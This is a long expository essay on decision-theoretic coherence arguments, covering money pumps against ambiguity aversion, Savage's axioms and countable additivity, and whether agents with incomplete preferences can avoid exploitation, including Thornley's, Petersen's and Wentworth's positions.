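In these examples, the agent knows the chances. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described people who also care about how well they know the chances. Suppose a woman can bet $100 on a fair coin, or on a ball drawn from an urn that contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. She would rather bet on heads than on red, and on tails than on black. No probabilities fit these preferences, because red and black would each need a probability below ½, but their probabilities must add up to 1.

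Ellsberg denied that such people throw away utility, and the forum post *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* claims that they can't be money-pumped. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue that they can, in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*. Their argument assumes much less than earlier ones, which relied on naive choice, a strong form of backward induction or detailed assumptions about the agent's preferences.

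Suppose she will learn whether the coin and the ball "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they match, a heads ticket and a red ticket pay the same, and so do a tails ticket and a black ticket. If they don't match, a heads ticket pays the same as a black one, and a red ticket the same as a tails one. There are two possibilities:

- On learning that they don't match, she would find the red ticket at least as good as the heads ticket. She would also find it at least as good if they matched. So her preference for heads over red will disappear whatever she learns.
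- On learning that they don't match, she would prefer the heads ticket to the red one. But these now pay the same as the black and tails tickets, so she would also prefer black to tails. If they matched, she would be indifferent between black and tails. So her preference for tails over black will disappear whatever she learns.

In the first case, she holds a heads ticket that pays $99.99 if she wins and costs her a cent if she loses, so it is a cent worse than an ordinary heads ticket either way. She can pay another cent to keep it and learn nothing more. Otherwise, she will learn whether the coin and ball match and then be able to swap her ticket for an ordinary red one. She knows she would swap whatever she learned. But she now prefers heads to red by more than two cents, so she pays. She could have kept her ticket for free by declining first to pay and then to swap. The second case works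 the same way, with tails and black.

The main assumption about learning is that once an agent learns something, only the payoffs that are still possible affect her preferences. Elga and Gustafsson compare this to holding a lottery ticket and learning that the winning number is 5 or 18. What the ticket would have paid for other numbers no longer matters. They stress that this assumption is weaker than independence, because it concerns her preferences after learning, not before, and many theories that reject independence can accept it.

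An updateless agent would reject it, so the pump won't persuade Garrabrant. The pump also assumes that the woman's preferences are complete and transitive and stay that way as she learns. It doesn't apply to someone who uses ambiguity only to break exact ties, since she wouldn't pay even a cent to avoid ambiguity. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that a full argument would also have to show that agents who don't care about ambiguity are safe from money pumps.

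*On The Independence Axiom* defends Ellsberg's choices with a formula for the growth rate of wealth when someone repeatedly stakes a fraction f of it on an event with probability p:

p × log(1 + f) + (1 − p) × log(1 − f).

For a fixed stake, the average growth rate is a straight line in p, so averaging over the possible urns gives the same rate as a known p equal to their average. The essay instead describes the formula as concave in p, which would mean that uncertainty about p lowers the average growth rate. The essay is right that knowing p would help her choose a better stake, but this only gives her a reason to find out more about the urn. It doesn't give her a reason to prefer a coin with the same average chance.

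### Continuity

For continuity, the last of the four conditions, Gustafsson has only what he calls almost a money-pump argument. You violate continuity if, for example, you prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but wouldn't accept any chance of death, however small, to get the second bar.

Suppose you prefer two bars to one, but prefer one bar to two bars with any risk of death. You would presumably still prefer two bars to one if the second bar cost you a cent. So if you had two bars and a one-in-a-trillion risk of death, you would pay a cent to remove the risk. You would pay the same cent if the risk were a billion times smaller, so a seller can collect a fixed amount from you for an arbitrarily small reduction in risk.

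But you do get something for your cent, so you aren't paying for what you could have kept for free. Gustafsson needs a new principle that forbids paying a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in the chances, and he concedes that it may be less plausible than the ban on ordinary money pumps. He also considers the opposite case, an agent that wants some prize infinitely more than anything else and so would pay any finite sum for the tiniest extra chance of winning it. He thinks this is fanatical.

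Someone who finds the principle unconvincing can keep the other three conditions. For example, an agent might always minimise its chance of death first, and use the expected number of candy bars only to break ties. Its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence, but no utility function represents them, because no finite number of candy bars could make up for even the smallest added risk of death.

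## Savage's theorem and the limits of dominance

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes known probabilities, and Wald's assumes known losses. In 1954 Savage assumed neither and derived an agent's probabilities and utilities together from its preferences between acts. An act assigns an outcome to each state of the world. For example, carrying an umbrella keeps you dry if it rains and leaves you with something extra to carry if it doesn't.

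Savage counted every assignment of outcomes to states as an act, including ones that nobody could perform. An agent can normally choose from only a few acts, but *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) explains that Savage thought it reasonable that a rational agent could compare any two acts.

### The sure-thing principle

Savage describes a businessman who is thinking of buying property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He decides he would buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would. Savage concludes that the businessman should buy it even though he doesn't know who will win. In general, if an agent would choose f over g on learning that an event happens, and also on learning that it doesn't, the agent should choose f over g now.

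Savage thought this principle too loose to be an axiom, because it mentions knowledge, which his framework doesn't define. He used it to motivate several formal axioms instead. Most decision theorists now use its name for just one of them:

> If two acts have the same outcomes whenever some event doesn't occur, the agent's preference between them doesn't depend on what those shared outcomes are.

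Suppose an urn contains 100 red balls and 200 others, which are green or blue in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and you can choose between these bets:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet on green | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on red or blue | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet on green or blue | $0 | $100 | $100 |

A person who dislikes ambiguity, like Ellsberg's bettors, may prefer red to green but "green or blue" to "red or blue". This breaks the axiom, because the second pair of bets differs from the first only in that both bets also pay $100 on blue. The common preferences in Allais's lotteries break it in the same way.

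*The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) proves that the axiom is equivalent to a kind of dominance condition when preferences over acts are complete and transitive. The condition applies to any two acts f and g and any division of the states into finitely many events. For each event, the agent compares versions of f and g that have been changed to give the same outcomes outside that event. If the agent finds f at least as good in every comparison, it must find f at least as good overall. If it also prefers f in at least one comparison, it must prefer f overall.

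### The axioms and the theorem

An event is null if changing what happens there never affects the agent's preferences. Savage's seven axioms are, in plain words:

- Ordering: preferences between acts are complete and transitive.
- Sure thing: the axiom above.
- Stable tastes: the agent prefers one outcome to another exactly when it prefers getting the first on any event that isn't null, with everything else unchanged.
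- Stable bets: which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize.
- Non-triviality: the agent isn't indifferent between all acts.
- Small events: if the agent prefers f to g, then for any outcome x, there is a way to divide the states into finitely many events such that changing f or g to yield x on any one of them leaves the preference unchanged.
- Outcome by outcome: if the agent finds f at least as good as every outcome g could yield, it finds f at least as good as g, and likewise with "at most as good". The same applies given any event.

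The theorem is:

> An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there are a finitely additive probability, under which every event can be divided in any proportion, and a bounded, nonconstant utility function such that the agent finds f at least as good as g exactly when f's expected utility is at least as high as g's.

Only one probability fits the preferences in this way, and the utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. "Bounded" means there is a limit to how good or bad outcomes can be. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) likens the result to a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem with subjective probabilities.

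The probabilities come from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose the agent regards the 1,024 possible results of ten coin tosses as equally likely. If it would rather bet on rain than on any 307 of these results, but would rather bet on any 308 of them than on rain, its probability for rain is between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or about 0.3. More tosses narrow the range. Once every event has a probability, acts with finitely many outcomes work like lotteries, and the agent's preferences between them supply the utilities.

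This uniqueness depends on each outcome having the same utility in every state. If the farmer who thinks a drought is 50% likely values every prize three times as much in a drought, her preferences can still satisfy all seven axioms. But Savage's theorem then represents her as believing a drought is 75% likely.

The small-events axiom is also an odd requirement of rationality. Together with non-triviality, it implies that there are infinitely many states, but an agent isn't irrational just because its world has finitely many.

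### Finite and countable additivity

If a probability is finitely additive, the probability that one of any finite number of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. A countably additive probability also follows this rule for any infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events.

Savage's theorem guarantees only finite additivity. Suppose the states are the positive whole numbers. Savage's axioms imply that any event can be split into two equally probable parts, but a single number can't be split, so each number must have a probability of zero. If the probability were countably additive, all the numbers together would also have a probability of zero, instead of 1.

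When there are more states than whole numbers, whether probabilities in Savage's model can be countably additive depends on set theory. Wakker's *Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage's foundations of statistics, 1954* (1993) explains that this is impossible under the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. Without this hypothesis, countably additive probabilities might exist, but nobody could construct one.

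Stinchcombe (1997), in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, describes a finitely additive probability that treats all whole numbers alike. A set's probability is the value that its share of the first N numbers approaches as N grows. Even numbers get ½, multiples of seven get 1/7, and powers of two get zero. For some sets the share never approaches a single value, but they can also be assigned probabilities consistently.

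### A better act with the same expected utility

Suppose someone draws n with this probability, and the ticket again pays 1/n dollars. The ticket is better than nothing whichever number he draws. But for any k, it pays more than 1/k only if n is less than k, which has probability zero, so its expected value can't be above zero. If utility changes smoothly with small amounts of money, the agent is indifferent between the ticket and nothing.

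The stable-tastes axiom doesn't forbid this. Baccelli and Hartmann show that it, too, is equivalent to a dominance condition, but one that applies only when each act has a constant outcome on each of finitely many events. The ticket's payout isn't constant on any event with positive probability.

An agent can't prefer the ticket to nothing and keep all of Savage's axioms. If it did, the small-events axiom would let us divide the numbers into finitely many events such that it still preferred the ticket to winning $1 on any one of them. But at least one of those events has a positive probability, so winning $1 on it has a higher expected utility than the ticket. The agent could choose the ticket to break a tie, but then expected utility wouldn't fully describe its choices.

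Stinchcombe calls this "not very much dominance", because the agent is certain that the ticket will pay less than any fixed amount you care to name. (Here "certain" means with a probability of 1.)

*Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance* (Wakker, 1993) examines how common such cases are. They arise whenever the available utilities include a whole interval and the probability is, loosely speaking, "constructive". In Wakker's example, the agent would exchange a ticket that pays 1/n when the number n comes up for one that pays 1/(n + 1), so it loses something whatever the number is. Wakker concludes that one can make a book against the agent.

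The loss has no fixed minimum, as when an agent sells the first ticket for nothing, so it isn't a sure loss in de Finetti's sense. The agent also has to trade when it is indifferent. Wakker also shows that the agent never prefers an act that is worse in every state, and that it prefers the better one if both acts have finitely many outcomes.

### Pumps that take a fixed amount

With other books, an agent whose probabilities aren't countably additive loses a fixed amount. The philosopher Ernest Adams published one in 1962. Suppose a fair coin decides between two ways of drawing a positive whole number. One gives 1 a probability of ½, 2 a probability of ¼, and so on, while the other gives every number the same probability, which must be zero. Overall, 1 has a probability of ¼, 2 has a probability of ⅛, and the probabilities of all the individual numbers add up to only ½. A bookmaker offers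 the agent 25 cents to accept a debt of 80 cents if the number is 1, then 12.5 cents to accept the same debt if it is 2, and so on. Each offer looks favourable, since the expected costs are 20 cents, 10 cents, and so on. But if the agent accepts them all, it collects 50 cents and owes 80 whichever number is drawn.

Adams's book needs infinitely many bets, so one could dismiss it along with Satan's apple. Teddy Seidenfeld and Mark Schervish found one in 1983 that needs only two trades. Suppose a coin lands heads or tails, and someone then draws a number:

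- On tails, he draws 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼, and so on.
- On heads, he tosses again to decide whether to draw in that way or to treat all numbers alike.

Treating all numbers alike gives each one probability zero. Each number is therefore half as likely on heads as on tails, so whichever number he announces, the agent's probability for heads falls from ½ to ⅓.

Suppose a gamble is worth 60 units of utility on tails and nothing on heads. Before the announcement it is worth 30, so the agent would give up one unit to exchange it for a certain 35. After the announcement it is worth 40, so the agent would give up another unit to get it back. The agent ends up with its original gamble and two fewer units of utility.

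A sophisticated agent would foresee this and refuse the first trade. But suppose it starts with the certain 35, and the seller plans to offer the gamble in exchange after the announcement. The agent knows it would accept, but it now values the gamble at only 30, so it would pay a unit to prevent the offer. It could have kept its 35 by refusing both the payment and the trade. This is the jammed switch case again, except that here the agent maximises expected utility throughout.

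In both examples, single numbers have positive probabilities, which Savage's axioms don't allow. Letting each number stand for a group of states that can be divided further would fix this. Stinchcombe reports that every probability that isn't countably additive has a similar flaw: for some event and some infinite list of possible announcements, the agent knows that its probability for the event will move in the same direction whichever announcement it hears.

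### The theorems of 2026

In *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, Shuo Li (2026) presents proofs from joint work with Jingni Yang that extend the indifference examples to a general impossibility result. Outcomes are amounts in some interval, with larger amounts better. Dominance requires the agent to prefer f to g if f is at least as good in every state and better throughout some non-null event.

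If the states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, no preferences satisfy both Savage's seven axioms and the dominance condition. Under the axiom of constructibility, the same is true of any larger infinite set of states.

The axiom of constructibility, an optional addition to standard set theory, is roughly the claim that every set can be built in stages by explicit definition.

The proof first finds an event with positive probability that splits into an infinite sequence of null pieces. When the states can be numbered, the individual states can serve as the pieces. Let g pay x everywhere, and let f pay the same plus a small bonus on the event, with the bonus shrinking towards zero from one piece to the next. The first k pieces have a total probability of zero, so they don't affect expected utility, and the bonuses on the rest are as small as we like if k is large enough. An increasing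 function can't jump at every point in an interval, so we can choose an x where utility doesn't jump. The two acts then have the same expected utility.

Li says the result extends Wakker's and Stinchcombe's particular examples to every probability that Savage's axioms allow. For numbered states, the advance is modest, because Stinchcombe had already noted in a footnote that any finitely additive probability of the relevant kind would work in his example, though he assumed a continuous utility function, which the new proof doesn't need. The uncountable case seems to be the larger contribution, but it depends on an axiom that many set theorists don't accept.

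The post says its theorem isn't a money pump, and that exploiting the indifference would require further assumptions about trade. In a separate comment, Li claims a simple Dutch book is also available.

*Savage Without Monotonicity*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, shows that expected utility can tie an act with a better one if Savage's assumptions supply a positive-probability event made of infinitely many null pieces and there are improvements whose utility shrinks to zero. It lists five ways to block this construction: requiring countable additivity, adding an explicit dominance axiom, or restricting the acts, the outcomes or the states. By the impossibility theorem, a dominance axiom is inconsistent with the other seven axioms when every act is allowed, so adopting one means giving up something else.

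### What the repairs cost

One repair is to consider only acts with finitely many outcomes, such as payments in whole cents up to some limit. Then an improvement on an event with positive probability always raises expected utility, and the agent doesn't need the outcome-by-outcome axiom. But the theorem no longer covers acts with continuously varying results, such as the time you might wait for a bus. This repair also doesn't stop Seidenfeld and Schervish's pump, because its acts have only a few outcomes. To stop it, we would also have to limit the number of things the agent might learn.

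Countable additivity prevents both problems. If f is better than g throughout an event with positive probability, then there must be a positive probability that f is better by at least some fixed positive amount. Otherwise the event would be a countable union of null events, which countable additivity makes null. Wakker notes that Savage's proof still works if we assign probabilities only to a suitable collection of events, and that Villegas found a condition in 1964 that makes the probability countably additive. Arrow used this condition in his 1965 version of Savage's theorem.

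The drawback is that some sets of states have no probability, so the agent can't evaluate bets on them. De Finetti considered this a major argument for finite additivity. Li thinks a general artificial intelligence should be able to evaluate every act, but doesn't claim that any physical system needs to. The restriction looks fairly harmless in practice, because there are more sets of whole numbers than finite descriptions, so nobody could state most of the bets in Savage's framework.

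The philosopher Yang Liu reports that defenders of countable additivity often appeal to standard mathematical practice, though one can build a rich theory of probability without it. Practice alone wouldn't show that an agent who violates countable additivity is irrational. The money pumps are a better argument, at least when an agent could face an infinite range of announcements.

Stinchcombe proposes adding states to hold the missing probability. In the two-trade pump, the announcements 1, 2, 3, … have a total probability of only ¾. He assigns the other ¼ to new states in which the coin landed heads but the number isn't an ordinary one. The agent's probability for heads is then ¾ × ⅓ + ¼ × 1 = ½, as it should be, and the announcements no longer always favour tails. In the ticket example, the new states have all the probability, and the ticket pays nothing in them, so the indifference is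 reasonable. De Finetti dismissed such states as fictitious. An agent that is sure the number will be an ordinary one could object that Stinchcombe has changed the problem.

We could instead treat the infinite case as an idealisation. Any actual device has a largest number it can print. If each number from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely, the ticket that pays 1/n dollars is worth about three quarters of a cent, and the agent prefers it to nothing. In the two-trade pump, an announcement of 500 would be almost conclusive evidence of heads.

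This seems the most natural reply, but it gives up Savage's exact theorem, which needs infinitely many states. With ten coin tosses, we can locate the probability of rain only to within about a thousandth. With finitely many states, preferences that satisfy the other six axioms may fit a range of probabilities, or none.

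## Incomplete preferences without exploitation

Savage's theorem, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity and independence all require complete preferences. So if an agent could leave some options unranked and never lose as a result, it could avoid every self-defeating choice without maximising expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, argued in 2023 that this is possible.

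### Gaps and ties

Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. She may be exactly indifferent, or she may have a preferential gap, meaning that she ranks neither as at least as good as the other. Thornley's test is to improve one option slightly. If she is indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to one makes her prefer it. But she may still have no preference between the egg and the album when the egg comes with a dollar, in which case she had a preferential gap between them. A much larger improvement, such as a million dollars, might well make her prefer the egg.

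She still has to pick something, and one choice can't distinguish a gap from a tie. But choices from several menus can, even if preferences are just dispositions to choose. Sami Petersen gives an example in the comments under his post *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Adapted to the egg and the album, it looks like this:

| She can choose from | She sometimes takes | She never takes |
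|---|---|---|
| Egg, egg plus $1, album | Egg plus $1, or album | Egg |
| Egg plus $1, album, album plus $1 | Egg plus $1, or album plus $1 | Album |

No complete and transitive ranking fits both rows. A tie between the album and the egg plus $1 would explain the first row, but she would then prefer the album plus $1 to the egg plus $1 and would always take the album plus $1 in the second row.

### A loss that no preference compels

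The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against gaps in 1997. Call the egg A, the egg less a dollar A−, and the album B. The woman prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of them. She starts with the egg and knows which offers are coming:

```
Swap the egg for the album?
├─ no:  A (egg)
└─ yes: Swap the album for the egg, less $1?
        ├─ no:  B (album)
        └─ yes: A− (egg, less $1)
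```

Her preferences allow each swap, but if she makes both, she ends up with A− when she could have kept A. Someone indifferent between A and B would prefer B to A−, so she would refuse the second swap.

But the woman's preferences don't compel her to lose the dollar either, because she can refuse one or both of the swaps without choosing anything she likes less than the alternative. Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss: never choose an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. Under this rule, once she has given up the egg, she can keep the album but can't swap it for the egg less a dollar.

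He argues that this rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what it will be offered, and it can reason by backward induction. Suppose the woman has turned down A and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule could make her act against a preference only if it ruled out Y for being worse than A and left her with Z, which she likes less than Y. By transitivity, Z would then also be worse than A. But then she would have foreseen that giving up A could only get her something worse, and she would have kept it.

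Someone with incomplete preferences who doesn't know what is coming can still lose, but so can someone with complete preferences. Thornley blames such losses on mistaken beliefs.

Taken literally, the rule can forbid every option you have. Suppose you turn down $5 for a ticket with a 90% chance of $10, the ticket loses, and someone then offers you $4. The rule forbids you to accept, since $4 is worse than the $5 you turned down, and it forbids you to leave with nothing for the same reason. When a reader raised this kind of case, Thornley agreed to apply the rule only if no uncertainty has been resolved since the refusal.

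### Gustafsson's precaution

Gustafsson has a stronger pump. He assumes that only what can still happen matters, so he thinks it can't be irrational to take A− instead of B once the egg is gone. But making both swaps is irrational, and he assumes that an irrational series of choices must include at least one irrational choice. So giving up the egg must have been the mistake. He concludes that you should never give up an option for a later choice between a slightly worse version of it and something you don't rank against either. He uses this requirement to build a longer series of offers in which, he argues, an agent with gaps has to lose.

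A reader of Thornley's post objected to this requirement with an example. Suppose you have no preference between apples and bananas. You can have a banana now, or choose later between an apple and a slightly worse banana. Under Gustafsson's requirement, you must take the banana now, even though you could wait and take the apple. If apples and bananas were exactly tied for you, even a tiny risk of ending up with the worse banana would be a reason not to wait. But if there is a gap in your preferences between them, they aren't tied, so that tiny risk doesn't decide the choice.

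The objection seems right. Thornley's rule also avoids Gustafsson's main complaint about resolute choice, which was that the resolute pizza customer has to refuse a slice she prefers. The woman with the album doesn't prefer anything else to it, and she uses the past only to choose between options that her preferences leave open.

### Petersen's general result

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* formalizes the idea with Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. Under this rule, an agent may pick any currently acceptable plan that wasn't already worse than some alternative at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that such an agent is "invulnerable", meaning that its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and that it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences leave it free to do either.

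This holds for naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers, although his proof for naive ones assumes that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The agent's preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as it never prefers the last option in a chain to the first when each option is at least as good as the next.

One might worry that such an agent would gradually lose the gaps in its preferences. After the woman gives up the egg for the album, she has to act as if she prefers the album to the egg less a dollar. After enough refusals, she might act as if she had a complete ranking. Petersen replies that we shouldn't confuse what an agent happened to choose with what it had to choose. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end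 up, but it could just as well have gone to the water.

This reply doesn't cover options that the agent never imagined, so Petersen proves separate limits for those. No gaps close unless later offers include new options, and then gaps can close only up to a limit set by the number of options that the agent can't compare with one another.

One commenter objected that Petersen had only moved the problem to the start, because the agent picks a plan there and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit that plan. Petersen answered that if the agent faced the same choice afresh, it might pick differently, which complete preferences without ties would rule out. Describing the agent as having incomplete or complete preferences therefore makes no difference within a single series of choices, but it does change what we should expect the agent to do in others, as with the two menus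 above.

### Thornley's claim about the theorems

Thornley called his post *There are no coherence theorems*. He means that no theorem says that an agent must be representable as maximising expected utility or else be liable to choose a dominated strategy. He isn't relying on the point that an agent may never meet anyone who exploits it. He denies that the theorems show, for every agent that doesn't maximise expected utility, that there is even one possible situation in which it would choose a dominated strategy. His post goes through the results that people usually cite:

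| Result | Why Thornley thinks it falls short |
|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's, Savage's and Bolker and Jeffrey's representation theorems | They don't mention dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | They restrict degrees of belief, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | It mentions neither dominated strategies nor preferences |
| Wald's complete class theorem | It assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start |
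| Gustafsson's money pumps | They depend on assumptions about choice that may be false, so they aren't theorems |

Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, which claimed to derive expected utility from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities. He says the paper overlooks completeness, and so treats preferences without cycles as if they were a full ranking. The paper also leaves out continuity. It simplifies an argument from a 1987 paper that assumed every axiom except independence.

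### Replies about the name and the substance

Some readers objected mainly to the title. habryka compared it to announcing that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold. He uses "coherence theorem" loosely, for any proof that an agent who follows certain principles will have a certain property. Thornley replied that the claim he was attacking would still be false, whatever people choose to call a coherence theorem. The Dutch book theorem clearly counts as one under Yudkowsky's looser formulation. But Thornley is still right that none of the theorems in his table proves, by itself, that an agent who avoids domination must maximise expected utility.

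Yudkowsky offered to supply the missing theorem. If you have cyclic preferences, he will charge you for trades that take you around the cycle. If you don't rank two goods, he will swap them in whichever direction completes a money pump, since you have no preference that would make you object. Once transitivity and completeness are established, he argued, the rest follows from Wald's theorem.

Thornley objected that an agent with no preference between two goods needn't accept every swap between them, and his rule specifies which ones to refuse. He also objected that the first money pump rules out only cyclic preferences, so it doesn't rule out the preferences of a pizza customer who prefers onion to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom but has a gap between onion and mushroom.

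Another reader tried to construct a money pump against this customer. She chooses between onion and mushroom, and if she takes mushroom, she can pay a cent to swap it for pineapple and another cent to swap that for onion. Thornley replied that she would foresee ending up with onion less two cents, so she would take the onion at the start. The reader then supposed that taking the onion at the start cost a cent. She would pay it, because onion less one cent is better than onion less two, but she might take the mushroom for free if the later swaps weren't available. Having more options later can therefore lead her to pay a cent now.

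Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but pointed out that it isn't dominated, since the agent prefers no available result to onion less a cent. The reader thought it looked bad enough to be a reason to keep transitivity. If the reader is right, the argument for transitivity needs a stricter standard than avoiding dominated choices.

Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete example of an agent that is incoherent but not dominated, and that steers the future. He ruled out trivial cases such as a rock, which avoids being dominated only because it wants nothing. He said an agent can be dominated by passing up free money as well as by paying it out. Another commenter suggested an agent that prefers one basket of apples and bananas to another only if the first has at least as much of both fruits and more of one. Combined with Thornley's rule, these preferences leave many baskets unranked but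 still give the agent plenty to aim for. Leaving an apple and a banana unranked wouldn't make an agent turn down a banana plus $10,000.

Others thought that agents with gaps in their preferences were possible but unnatural, since filling the gaps usually gives an equally capable agent that needs neither a special rule nor a memory of everything it has turned down. Thornley allowed that powerful agents might well turn out to be close to expected utility maximisers for a reason like this. He was arguing against the idea that an agent with gaps must fill them to avoid dominated choices.

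### A search for the missing theorem

*Let's look for coherence theorems* (2023) tries to state the missing theorem precisely. In its setup, a player makes a series of moves while receiving information about a hidden state. The conjecture is that a strategy is dominated unless it is best for some probabilities and utilities. The utilities only have to respect the player's ranking of outcomes, which may be incomplete.

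The post disproves this with a game in which someone has secretly chosen a whole number. You can pass or name a number. You lose if you name the secret number and win if you name any other. You prefer winning to passing and passing to losing.

Passing isn't dominated, because whatever number you planned to name might be the secret one. But it doesn't maximise expected utility either. Give passing a utility of 0, winning W and losing −L. If the number you name has probability p of being the secret one, your expected utility is

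(1 − p) × W − p × L = W − p × (W + L).

This is positive if p is less than W/(W + L). There are infinitely many whole numbers, so some must have a probability below that limit, however terrible losing would be. Playing one of those numbers is better than passing.

One reader objected that refusing every bet just because you might lose passes up free money. The author replied that this objection depends on the odds, but a theorem of this kind is supposed to show why the player should have odds at all.

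The counterexample depends on infinity, as do the undominated policies that fit no prior in Wald's theory. It doesn't depend on gaps in the player's preferences, since the player ranks all three outcomes. If the secret number had to be between 1 and 10, passing would be best for someone who thought all ten numbers equally likely and for whom L was more than nine times W. The post proposes using Wald's theorem to prove the conjecture for games in which only the first move matters. It leaves open whether the conjecture holds for longer games with a fixed maximum length.

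### Sets of utility functions

Dropping completeness doesn't leave an agent's preferences without any structure. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that if they meet versions of the other conditions, some utility function agrees with all of them, though it also ranks options that the agent doesn't. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok later proved an exact version. For lotteries over finitely many outcomes, it is:

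> An agent's preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if there is a set of utility functions such that the agent finds X at least as good as Y exactly when every function in the set assigns X at least as much expected utility as Y.

Here independence applies to "at least as good" as well as to strict preference. Continuity means that if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as the corresponding lottery in a second sequence, and both sequences converge, then the limit of the first is at least as good as the limit of the second.

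The proof uses separating hyperplanes again. Independence implies that the preference between two lotteries p and q depends only on the difference in their probabilities, p − q. The differences for which the agent considers p no worse than q form a convex set, and a hyperplane separates this set from each difference outside it. The slopes of these hyperplanes give the utility functions. If the preferences are complete, one function is enough.

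Thornley gives an example in the comments under *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), a post by John Wentworth and David Lorell. Someone judges careers by love and money, but her exchange rate between them is imprecise. She gives love a weight of anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and money the rest:

| Career | Love | Money | Total if love gets 0.4 | Total if love gets 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
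| Better-paid accountant | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Musician | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

The better-paid accountant's job ranks above the ordinary one at every weight. Neither accountant's job ranks above the musician's job at every weight, or below it at every weight, so she has a gap in her preferences between each of them and the musician's job.

The theorem takes probabilities as given. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, drops completeness from a standard set of axioms that apply when probabilities are unknown. He gets a convex set of expected utilities in which the value of an outcome can depend on the state, but at least one member of the set must pair a single probability distribution with a single utility function. The intervals between an agent's buying and selling prices are a special case, with a set of probabilities and one scale of value.

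### Committees with vetoes

Wentworth's 2019 post *Why Subagents?* had given these sets a more concrete interpretation, in which each utility function belongs to a committee member, or "subagent", who can veto any trade. He argued that a market works like this, because nobody has to accept a trade that makes them worse off. An efficient market can't be exploited, but its final state depends on the order in which offers arrive, so no single utility function describes it.

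Nate Soares, in a conversation that became *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, persuaded him that he had overlooked contracts. Wentworth returned to the subject partly because Thornley uses preferential gaps in designs for AI systems that allow people to shut them down. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and Lorell argue that a committee with gaps can do better by agreeing in advance to fill them. In their example, David and John have to share a pizza. These are three of their utilities:

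| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. Treating these missing preferences as ties would give all three the same utility, even though pepperoni is preferred to mushroom.

Suppose a coin decides what happens next. On heads, they have a mushroom pizza and someone offers anchovy for it. On tails, they have an anchovy pizza and someone offers pepperoni. Without a contract, John vetoes the first trade and David vetoes the second. If they both give up their vetoes beforehand, both expect to gain:

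| | Heads | Tails | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | 2 | 1.5 |
| Contract | Anchovy | Pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |

Their chance of anchovy is still one half. The contract just replaces the chance of mushroom with an equal chance of pepperoni.

If the odds are uneven, they may have to randomise. With a one-in-four chance of heads, the full contract would lower David's expected utility from 2.5 to 2.25, because he would usually give up anchovy. But if John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with probability 1/3, the chance of anchovy stays at three quarters. David's expected utility then rises from 2.5 to 2.75, and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

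Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps like these has an incentive to fill them, and that only an agent with a single utility function has no such incentive. They note some weaknesses in the argument. For example, it assumes that David and John agree about how likely each offer is, and that they think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they vote on each trade.

### Is the contract needed?

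Thornley's reply in the comments is that the loss comes from the vetoes, not from the gaps. He proposes what he calls the Caprice Rule. The agent compares whole plans, rules out any plan that another beats on at least one utility function and at least matches on the rest, and chooses arbitrarily among the others. With a fair coin, there are four plans:

| Plan | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|
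| Refuse both trades | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept both trades | 2.5 | 2 |
| Accept only anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Accept only pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The rule excludes refusing both trades, because accepting both is better for David and for John, but it allows the other three plans. An agent that follows it therefore makes the gain without signing anything, and still has no preference between anchovy and the other two toppings. It never has to act against a preference when offered a trade, because it has a gap between the two pizzas in each one.

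Wentworth answered that real agents don't know which trades they will be offered. Thornley replied that they can use probabilities. Suppose the agent has a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, which it might later be able to swap for pepperoni. If the chance of that second offer is 80%, planning to accept both swaps gives David an expected utility of 2.2 and John 2.6. Both would get less from mushroom, so the agent swaps. If the chance is 20%, John's expected utility is only 1.4, and the agent may keep the mushroom.

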